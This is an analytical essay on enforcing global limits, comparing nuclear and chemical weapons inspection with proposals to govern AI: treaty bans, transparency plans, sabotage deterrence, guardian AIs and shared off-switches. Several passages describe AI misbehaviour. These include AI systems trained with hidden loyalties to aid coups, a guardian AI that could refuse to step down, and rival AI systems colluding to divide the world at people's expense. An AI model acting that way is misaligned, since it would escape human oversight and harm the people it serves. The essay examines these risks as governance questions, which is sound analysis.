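South Africa gave inspectors the least trouble. It built six bombs in secret while outside the NPT, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and admitted the programme in 1993. Inspectors had not seen the bombs being made, so they had to use old operating records to work out how much enriched uranium the country should have. The government opened its former weapons sites, and the inspectors found no sign that it was hiding anything. Nobody had to enforce the result, because South Africa had already decided to disarm.

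Iraq had been a party to the NPT since it took effect, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had also run a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The Security Council then gave inspectors the power to go anywhere and destroy what they found. Despite Iraqi obstruction, the inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme by the late 1990s. They left in 1998, returned in 2002 and reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 anyway, and found no nuclear weapons programme.

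The 1991 discovery led the IAEA to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept this voluntary agreement must also declare uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only a day's notice, and take samples that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. The protocol makes it much harder to hide a programme, but somebody still has to know roughly where to look.

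In North Korea, inspectors found evidence of cheating early. Their samples in 1992 suggested that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 deal froze its known plutonium production, but the deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

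On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty after all. It claimed that it had already served nearly all of the three-month notice period in 1993 and did not need to start again. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that the IAEA's board told the Security Council that February that the agency could no longer verify what had happened to the nuclear material, and that the treaty's members never issued a statement on the withdrawal. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given more than ten years' warning, but nobody with the power to stop North Korea was willing to accept the consequences of doing so.

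Iran kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Under a 2015 deal with six major powers, it limited its enrichment and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines as well as its main plants. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran then exceeded the limits in stages and reduced the inspectors' access.

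By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. Inspectors could still verify this stock, though they had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. That November the board was still asking what had become of the uranium, and in 2026 the United States went to war with Iran again. The strikes seriously damaged the plants but left inspectors knowing less about the uranium than before.

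### Chemical weapons and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats its parties more equally than the NPT because it bans chemical weapons for all of them. It also provides a stronger check on hidden sites, because any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

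In return, the accused state can limit what inspectors see, which is called managed access. Its officials may cover equipment, log off computers and put away sensitive papers. They may let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which the inspectors pick at random, or limit a chemical test to showing whether a banned substance is present. Managed access is a form of structured transparency that does not use cryptography. A state may also take account of its constitution's rules on searches, so the convention does not require it to abolish its citizens' protection against searches without a warrant. But if it withholds access, it has to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

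Managed access is probably the best existing model for combining a strict ban with privacy, but its hardest use has not been tested because no party has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government that demanded one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

### Who gave up what

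Under the NPT, states gave up some sovereignty. People who work in the nuclear industry accepted cameras and questions, but hardly anyone else noticed a difference. The five recognised nuclear powers gave up the least, since they kept their weapons and choose which civilian plants to open to inspectors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions about these five covered only "selected facilities", from which the states could withdraw material.

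As ordinary policy, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was a very good bargain. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and preventing the rest from getting them has not required governments to search people's homes. But inspectors could leave homes alone because making bomb material takes a large plant. If people could make nuclear weapons from common materials, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, inspectors would have to search much more widely, and the NPT would offer little guidance on how to do that without destroying privacy.

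The bargain also depends on consent. Article X, quoted in Nielsen and Simpson (2004), gives a party the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough, but it must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. The drafters took most of this wording from an earlier treaty on nuclear tests.

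Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the treaty's 56 years. One case is not enough to establish a rate, but if a party left every 56 years on average, the chance that none would leave in 1,000 years would be less than 1 in 50 million. Someone who wanted the treaty to last forever might therefore want to forbid leaving.

If states had no right to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they could no longer use it to acquire nuclear technology and then lawfully leave, and the Security Council would have clearer grounds to act against those that tried. But North Korea was already breaking the treaty when it left, so a ban on leaving would probably not have stopped it. Someone has to be ready to coerce a state that wants to leave. Under present arrangements, that would mostly be the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, which can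 veto any Security Council action against themselves.

If the NPT forbade withdrawal, the states without nuclear weapons would lose much of their bargaining power, because threatening to leave is one of the few ways they can press the nuclear powers to disarm. Many might never have joined on such terms. They accepted the treaty for only 25 years at first, and when they extended it indefinitely in 1995, they kept Article X, which lets a state leave with three months' notice. A state that wanted a bomb and could not leave openly would also have more reason to cheat in secret, which would give other states less warning. Inspectors could still count plutonium, but states would no longer be renewing their consent by staying, and the unequal terms of 1968 would become permanent.

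### AI treaties on the nuclear model

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty attached to the book would ban ASI everywhere. A note to its *Article I* acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel got nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and that North Korea got them after leaving it. The note treats one ASI built outside the treaty as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so the treaty could not tolerate even one such failure. The treaty would keep any AI chips that could lead to ASI from countries that refused to join.

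Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have since revised the proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and bring in other countries later. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. States would track AI chips and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

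The proposal also restricts research. Under the book's *Article VIII*, the restricted subjects include more efficient ways to build or run frontier AI, training methods for ordinary consumer hardware, better AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. An international agency would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. No country could fund, teach or publish banned research. The later version narrows the restrictions somewhat and explicitly permits applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

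Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on chips would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. One invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, reduced it by a factor of seven. If research continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. They would rather restrict the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who can do the research. These people would give up some freedom of inquiry so that everyone else could keep their privacy.

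Those people would also give up some privacy. *Article IX* of the book's treaty suggests interviewing researchers, placing auditors in selected organisations, and monitoring the employment and whereabouts of people who have worked on restricted subjects or now work on related ones. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues cited similar checks on scientists as a reason not to rely on inspection. The restrictions on publishing could also conflict with constitutional rights. The United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and in 1979 its government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this secrecy violated freedom of speech.

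Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might control an ASI. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that their agreement is less dangerous than milder regulation. They also intend the halt to end once ASI can be built safely, perhaps after decades, whereas a permanent ban would require somebody to monitor researchers forever.

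The agreement does not fully solve Baruch's problem with the veto either. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would act only by unanimous consent. If either country cheated, it could presumably stop the council from confirming the violation. Other members could still respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, limited cyber or military attacks.

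A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but during those months the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build ASI. After it left, they could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build ASI. This comes close to forbidding exit, since the main rule would still be enforced against a country that had left.

### Whether AI research should be public

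*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, sets out a very different plan. The United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Governments inspect chip factories and data centres and limit how fast AI improves, but companies publish nearly all their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

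The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this policy with three others, and gives rough estimates of how much new knowledge about algorithms would leak under each:

| Policy | What the public learns | What researchers must accept | Share of algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except the weights | Publishing their methods | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved | Working at a guarded site | About 47% |
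| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Staying on site, with no outside communication | About 14% |
| Shutdown | There is no new large-scale research to report | Stopping such research | Not applicable |

One argument for publishing research is that regulators would otherwise have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate, who have an obvious conflict of interest. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in a company's safety claims. Publishing makes it harder to train an AI to secretly serve its makers, and gives companies less reason to race, since rivals would immediately share any advantage. The plan concedes that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them and that published algorithms would help covert projects, but it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects.

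Plan A would also restrict freedom. The two governments would decide which algorithms companies could develop, and companies would lose the right to keep most of their methods secret. People using AI for high-risk work, such as designing robots or studying pandemics, would have their sessions logged. Most other users could choose services that kept no record, but only with models somewhat less capable than the best.

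Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan by comparing its chip rules with the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Those rules are a nuisance for factories and pharmacies but have not produced a police state. The blog post admits that a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a real loss. It also accepts that governments might someday have to tax ordinary computers or require changes to their chips.

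Some critics of Plan A want even stricter limits on publishing than MIRI's, including penalties for researchers who share discoveries with one another. They fear that someone will find an algorithm so efficient that a modest computer could run a superhuman AI. Nobody could undo the mistake of publishing it, whereas a government can relax a secrecy rule later. Supporters of publication answer that most progress still depends on large amounts of computing, and that people cannot judge the dangers of AI if they are not allowed to discuss how it works.

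The amount of computing that dangerous AI will need therefore matters a great deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model of the same ability would need only about one device in a million after ten years. Publication looks reasonably safe while computing is the main obstacle, and it gives people the information they need to object to what companies and governments are doing. A permanent right to publish would be much riskier, unless governments could also keep algorithmic progress slow.

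Somebody would still have to decide which algorithms were too dangerous, and two governments could disagree about what to ban even if they could see everything in each other's data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the plan's openness but criticises it for having no actual decision procedures.

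## Who enforces: a balance of powers or a single guardian

The agreements on nuclear weapons and AI all depend on somebody strong enough to stop a violator. A permanent floor complicates this because it guarantees, among other things, that nobody ever gains a power that others cannot take back. The simplest version of that guarantee is a power cap, which has to bind everyone. But the enforcer has to be stronger than the actors it restrains, so it seems certain to break the cap itself.

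### Ten powers and a 15% cap

Suppose ten states each hold 10% of the world's power and agree that none may ever hold more than 15%. If two of them secretly joined forces, they would hold 20%. A lone enforcer would need more than 20% to be sure of beating them, which the cap forbids. If the enforcer were one of the ten and grew at the expense of the other nine equally, its rivals would shrink as it grew, so it would need just over 18%, which is still above the cap. A looser cap doesn't help, because a lone enforcer has to be over the limit itself to overpower an actor that has just gone over it.

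The other eight could enforce the cap together. They would have 80% against 20%, and none of them would need more than its own 10%. Whether this works depends on how much easier it is to defend than to attack. If each unit of defending power can hold off five units of attacking power, the two colluders defend themselves as though they had 100%, and the eight cannot defeat them. The more powers collude, the smaller the advantage they need:

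| Powers that collude | Colluders against the rest | Defensive advantage at which the colluders hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% against 90% | More than 9-fold |
| 2 | 20% against 80% | More than 4-fold |
| 3 | 30% against 70% | More than 2.3-fold |
| 4 | 40% against 60% | More than 1.5-fold |

If attack is more than four times as effective as defence, the two colluders could instead overrun the other eight by striking first. Eight powers can therefore restrain two reliably only if neither attack nor defence has more than a four-fold advantage and all eight take part. If three of them stay neutral, the other five have 50% against 20%, and the colluders can hold out if defence has more than a 2.5-fold advantage. If the eight bind themselves so tightly that they always act as one, they become a single power with 80%.

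Real power can't be added up this simply. North Korea has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but its nuclear weapons make much richer states reluctant to attack it.

### The case for a guardian

Thomas Hobbes accepted that nothing could bind the enforcer. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that people with no common power over them live in a state of war, partly because they are so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or finding allies. Promises to keep the peace don't help, because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the others will follow. People therefore have good reason to submit to a sovereign, who promises them nothing in return and so can never break the agreement.

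Although kings were always ready to fight one another, Hobbes did not think they needed a sovereign above them, because their subjects could still farm and trade. Mass-casualty technology weakens that argument. If a small group in any country could kill millions of people worldwide, states would be about as exposed to one another as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the modern version of the argument. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. The idea is broader than that of a guardian, since a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. All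 singletons can solve global coordination problems. They could prevent arms races, a wasteful scramble for space, and competition that slowly replaced people with something nobody values. Bostrom adds that a superintelligent singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, because it could enforce a few background conditions and otherwise leave people alone. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually.

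In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagined a guardian AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block any technology that threatened this work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

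His case rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people need less money and intelligence to do great damage.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor what others are developing.
4. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely transform the world straight away.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

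The second premise is open to the doubts about lone attackers discussed earlier. The fourth faces a more direct objection. According to *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a far more powerful AI friendly. Goertzel replies to a related worry, that the Nanny would become a selfish dictator, by pointing out that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology. This is fair, but a machine with no selfish desires could still have badly specified goals. He concedes that this problem has no perfect solution, and that the Nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to listen when people say it has misunderstood.

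If the Nanny's programming failed to make it leave after 200 years, nobody could force it to. The fifth premise, that the Nanny is temporary, also makes it a poor fit for a permanent floor. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would hold back much more intelligent AI forever. A permanent floor would need something closer to that version, and people would have to give up hope of the guardian's rule ending.

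### How a guardian goes wrong

Immanuel Kant wanted peace between states as much as Hobbes wanted it within them, but he rejected a world ruler as the means. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he preferred even a world of rival states to one in which a single power had absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy. That collapse would at least end the despotism, but AI might prevent it. Large empires were hard to govern because messages travelled slowly and distant officials pursued their own interests, and a guardian with loyal AI officials would have neither problem.

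The economist Bryan Caplan estimated this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He thought twentieth-century totalitarian regimes had weakened mainly because later leaders lost the founders' zeal and because people could compare their lives with those in richer and freer countries. Under a world government, there would be no other countries for comparison. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. Nobody can test these guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much he thought the risk depended on having more than one country.

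Bostrom makes much the same point with the phrase "All the eggs are in one basket." When an ordinary state fails, its people can emigrate, its competitors can overtake it, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. He suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, though the singleton would still decide how different they could be.

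A guardian that began well could also fall into the wrong hands. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, and enough refusals could stop a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader personally.
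- An insider could train AI systems to have secret loyalties, which would remain hidden while governments and armies came to rely on the systems.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

A guardian staffed by AI would be exposed to all three, and whoever captured it would control the world instead of one country. More people would also try to capture it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of many centres of power, notes that the chance of ultimate power attracts fierce competition inside an organisation, which ruthless people tend to win. The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* include rules that forbid AI systems from assisting a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most capable systems, which is already a step away from a single guardian.

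Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government, giving the world a guardian it had not chosen. The project would have to decide whose instructions its systems should follow when their written rules were unclear, and the obvious choice is its own board. If those systems then improved themselves very quickly, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could resist it. It might then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every army without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a rival.

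To lower the risk of autocracy, Forethought would prefer the AGI project to belong to a coalition of democratic governments rather than a company or a single state. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Votes would be weighted so that small countries did not have far more influence per person than large ones. The weights would be fixed so that no country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, although they could become very unfair over time. The arrangement would also be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements, but this safeguard may be hard to rely on. Intelsat's members could make one another renegotiate because none of them had an army of superintelligent machines, whereas by the time the AGI agreement was due for renegotiation, the project would be stronger than anyone who wanted to enforce it.

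Trying to create a guardian could also start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure countries that feared it would use powerful AI to destroy them. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI systems follow, use hardware to prevent certain capabilities, and restrict how its officials use the systems. But a promise made before a country gains a decisive advantage may not bind it afterwards. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forecast posted online, gives a bid for dominance by one country a one in four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, compared with three in four for an attempt to share power. These figures are one person's guesses, based on the reasoning that a country racing for dominance in secret has little time for safety and that its rivals may attack if they find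 out.

### Restraint without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney rejects Hobbes's choice between war and a sovereign. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he traces a republican tradition that feared both anarchy, where nobody restrains anyone, and hierarchy, where one power restrains everyone else. His alternative is "negarchy", in which the members of an order restrain one another. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on each other but kept their own militias, and the constitution divided the central government against itself, so neither a single state nor the central government could easily dominate the rest. Deudney thinks that nuclear weapons make a similar system necessary for the whole world, partly because they let one leader decide to start a catastrophic war. His example is encouraging, but it also casts doubt on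 whether such an order can be permanent, since it lasted about seventy years and ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

A balance could also rest on sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to disable any rival's AI project that threatens to dominate them, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would begin by spying. It could then secretly damage a training run, openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. A data centre buried for protection could take three to five times as long to build, and spies and hackers could still get in.

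This is an appealing way to enforce a power cap because no state has to exceed the cap itself. Data centres are easier to damage than to defend, so a weaker state can restrain a stronger one, and every capable state can in effect veto another's bid for dominance.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out a simple model of a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. The strike is worth making only if the prize is larger than

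*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If π is 10%, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize has to be worth more than 910, about nine times the damage from retaliation. But a country that won a race to AGI and kept control of it would be too strong to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM never depended on retaliation, because states would sabotage a project before it succeeded. That is a good answer, but it requires the sabotage to work.

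MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would usually only delay an AI project, since developers can go back to a saved copy of their model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear program, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. Hendrycks and Khoja think that delay is still useful. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, and if it fortified its projects and refused all inspections, its rivals would learn what it intended.

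*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects were fortified against hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Politicians might also hesitate too long. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that many would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but also weaken deterrence.

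Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, combines these doubts into an estimate. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American ASI to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage slows AI by six months or more. Even MAIM's advocates do not offer it as a permanent solution. *Superintelligence Strategy* states that the standoff is not meant to last for decades, and expresses the hope that the threat of sabotage will push states towards inspections and agreements that can replace it.

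A third kind of balance might form among AI systems. If many systems were similarly strong, the leader could perhaps defeat any one rival but not a coalition, much as European states combined against whichever neighbour was growing too strong. People would also get more than one chance to build a safe system, since the other systems could contain the first unsafe one. This balance depends on the leader not pulling too far ahead. If a rival is three months behind and capabilities double every six months, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable. If capabilities double every week, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable, and a coalition of a few dozen rivals would be of little use.

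Such a balance need not favour people either. AI systems that spent all their resources on growth could outcompete those that spent some on human welfare. Rival systems could also gain more by dividing the world between them than by protecting people with little bargaining power. Seven AI systems could collude in this way, each taking about 14%, without breaking a 15% cap.

Any balance of powers has trouble stopping a weapon that one person can use. Deterrence works on states because they want to survive and have something to lose. A person who wants to release a plague may have almost none of the world's power and no interest in surviving. Under a balance, each country would police its own territory, so the world would be no safer than its least careful country. If ten countries each had an independent 99% chance of stopping every such attack over some period, the chance that all ten succeeded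 would be about 90%. A single guardian that was equally good everywhere might have a 99% chance of stopping every attack worldwide, which is the best argument for having one.

### Noticing in time

A balance also depends on its members acting while they still can. If one of the ten equal powers begins doubling its power at a steady rate while the others stand still, it passes the 15% cap after about two-thirds of a doubling and has more than half of all power after a little over three doublings. The others have about two and a half doublings to notice the breach, agree on a response and carry it out. That is two and a half years if each doubling takes a year, and about eleven weeks if it takes a month. A guardian would face the same deadline but would not have to negotiate with anyone.

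Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks suggested drawing one at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a country could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. States could demand inspections, but the threat behind that demand only works if they can already detect violations. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works with vague limits. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out. They also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce ASI.

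Vague limits may be enough to keep a cautious rival well short of them. They are less useful for a power cap, where the others have to agree that somebody has crossed 15% before they act. A limit on AI capabilities would face the same problem. Suppose AI companies agreed not to let any model's perplexity fall below a certain figure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

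Such a limit would be easy to get around, because predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. A company that had reached the limit could use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to make its systems more capable without improving their predictions of text. Any cap would create a similar temptation. Companies would respond to a cap on chips by looking for better algorithms, and a state could build weapons while keeping its wealth below a cap on wealth. A cap would probably need several measures at once, and somebody with the authority to replace them when they stopped working.

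### Dividing the enforcer

Several proposals try to combine the speed of a single guardian with a balance of powers, which is slower but harder to capture or abuse. One approach is to have several parties share control of a single enforcer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, recommends preparing an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development worldwide, perhaps for decades. It favors having many countries enforce the halt together under equal rules, because a single country with a decisive advantage could impose a halt on everyone else and keep the power afterwards.

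The earlier example required all five keyholders to agree. Requiring fewer keys makes abuse easier but a blocked emergency response less likely. Suppose there are seven keyholders and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt:

| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt keyholders can act alone | Chance that they can block a necessary action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
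| 4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

The right number of keys depends on what they authorize. Three might be enough for a pause in AI training, because an unnecessary pause wastes time and money but people can end it. A missile strike might need five. The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that keyholders are corrupted independently. If one country pressured several of them, or they all relied on the same AI adviser, the chance of corruption would be much closer to 10% than to the small figures in the table.

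One extension of deterrence by sabotage would put most advanced computing in a few monitored places under an international body, but would not make that body the only enforcer. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computers without the body's consent. As a last resort, any state with the means could destroy the computers, so they would be built far from cities. It would be hard for one group to gain control of every means of enforcement, and no majority could protect a dangerous project. But a 30% bloc could repeatedly halt everyone's work to extract concessions, and a state that attacked alone might start the war the system was designed to prevent.

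Another hybrid has several enforcers, each with a veto over the others. Human institutions of this kind tend to be slow, and the UN Security Council cannot act against any of its five permanent members. AI enforcers could deliberate much faster. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a possible treaty under which ASIs, whose obedience to the treaty every side could verify, would prevent any country from taking over a large part of the others. Capturing one of these systems would not be enough to misuse their joint power. But if they all descended from the same model, they could all share a flaw or secret loyalty, so different countries would need to develop them separately. Nobody yet knows how to verify an ASI's loyalties well enough for such a treaty.

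Finally, an enforcer might have the power to block but not to command. An off switch for large training runs cannot be used to collect taxes, arrest critics or choose anyone's religion. The enforcer could also act quickly, because stopping a machine takes less planning than governing a country. But a broad power to block easily becomes a power to command. Someone who could switch off every AI system could threaten to shut down hospitals unless a parliament passed a particular law. That threat would grow as people came to depend on AI, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the cost of switching it off could become prohibitive. Even a narrow switch would give its holders a route to dominance if they could stop their rivals' projects and spare their own.

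Three restrictions would make this harder. The switch could cover only new training above an agreed limit, so that nobody could use it against services already running. Every halt could apply equally to all projects, including the keyholders' own. And a small number of keyholders could order a halt of a few weeks, but only a larger number could extend it, which would allow a fast response without giving a few people lasting control. The keyholders would still have to use sanctions, sabotage or force to stop a country that had disconnected its computers from the switch. Such an enforcer might restrain AI projects for as long as dangerous AI required large data centres, but it could do nothing about a virus that somebody had already released.

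## The right to leave for space and the reach of enforcement

Every enforcer described so far works on one planet, where a signal can reach anyone in a fraction of a second and a missile in less than an hour. People who settled around another star would be years away from anyone who could stop them. That distance attracts people who want to live under their own rules, but it would also put them beyond any protection enforced from Earth.

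### Why people value exit

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm, club or state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave makes leaders take complaints more seriously. But exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to go. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had encouraged their critics to go into exile. He later found the opposite effect in East Germany, where the flight of thousands in 1989 helped set off the protests that brought down the government.

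In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick based a political ideal on everyone's right to leave their community. People may found any kind of community, even one with strict religious or communist rules, because members who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. Nozick recognised that some communities would try to keep their members, so a central authority would have to protect the right to leave. He also saw difficulties with people who owe their community something, such as the cost of an education, and with children, who need to learn that other ways of living exist.

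International law protects a more modest right to leave any country, including one's own, under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966). Governments may restrict this right by law where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The UN Human Rights Committee reads this exception narrowly, and wrote in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. Governments would have a much better case for stopping settlers who could build a weapon that threatened everyone they left behind.

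The covenant does not oblige other countries to admit anyone. Many people therefore have a right to leave but nowhere to go. Empty planets would solve that problem. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who saw a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics" in outer space.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are internationally responsible for what their nationals do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise private activities there. A group that left for another star would therefore still legally be under its home country's supervision. But officials would wait more than eight years for a reply to a message sent to even the nearest star, and the home country could leave the treaty on a year's notice.

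### How far an enforcer can reach

An enforcer can protect people only within its enforcement reach, the region in which it can detect and stop a violation in time. Suppose that a settlement *d* light years away begins a forbidden project that takes *T* years. Light from the project takes *d* years to reach the enforcer, and ships travelling at a fraction *v* of the speed of light then take *d*/*v* years to arrive. The enforcer is in time only if

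*d* ≤ *T* / (1 + 1/*v*).

If the project takes ten years and the ships travel at half the speed of light, the reach of enforcement is 3.3 light years, which is less than the 4.2 light years to the nearest star. Even ships travelling at nearly the speed of light would extend the reach to only about 5 light years.

Ordinary government seems to need much shorter communication delays. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time it took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century.

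Some rules might survive without a distant enforcer. *Celestial Anarchy* argues from economic theory and history that private enforcement can sustain property rights in space without a sovereign. Traders may well keep their promises to partners they hope to deal with again. But that incentive gives no protection against settlers who don't want to trade, or against a disaster that leaves no partners alive.

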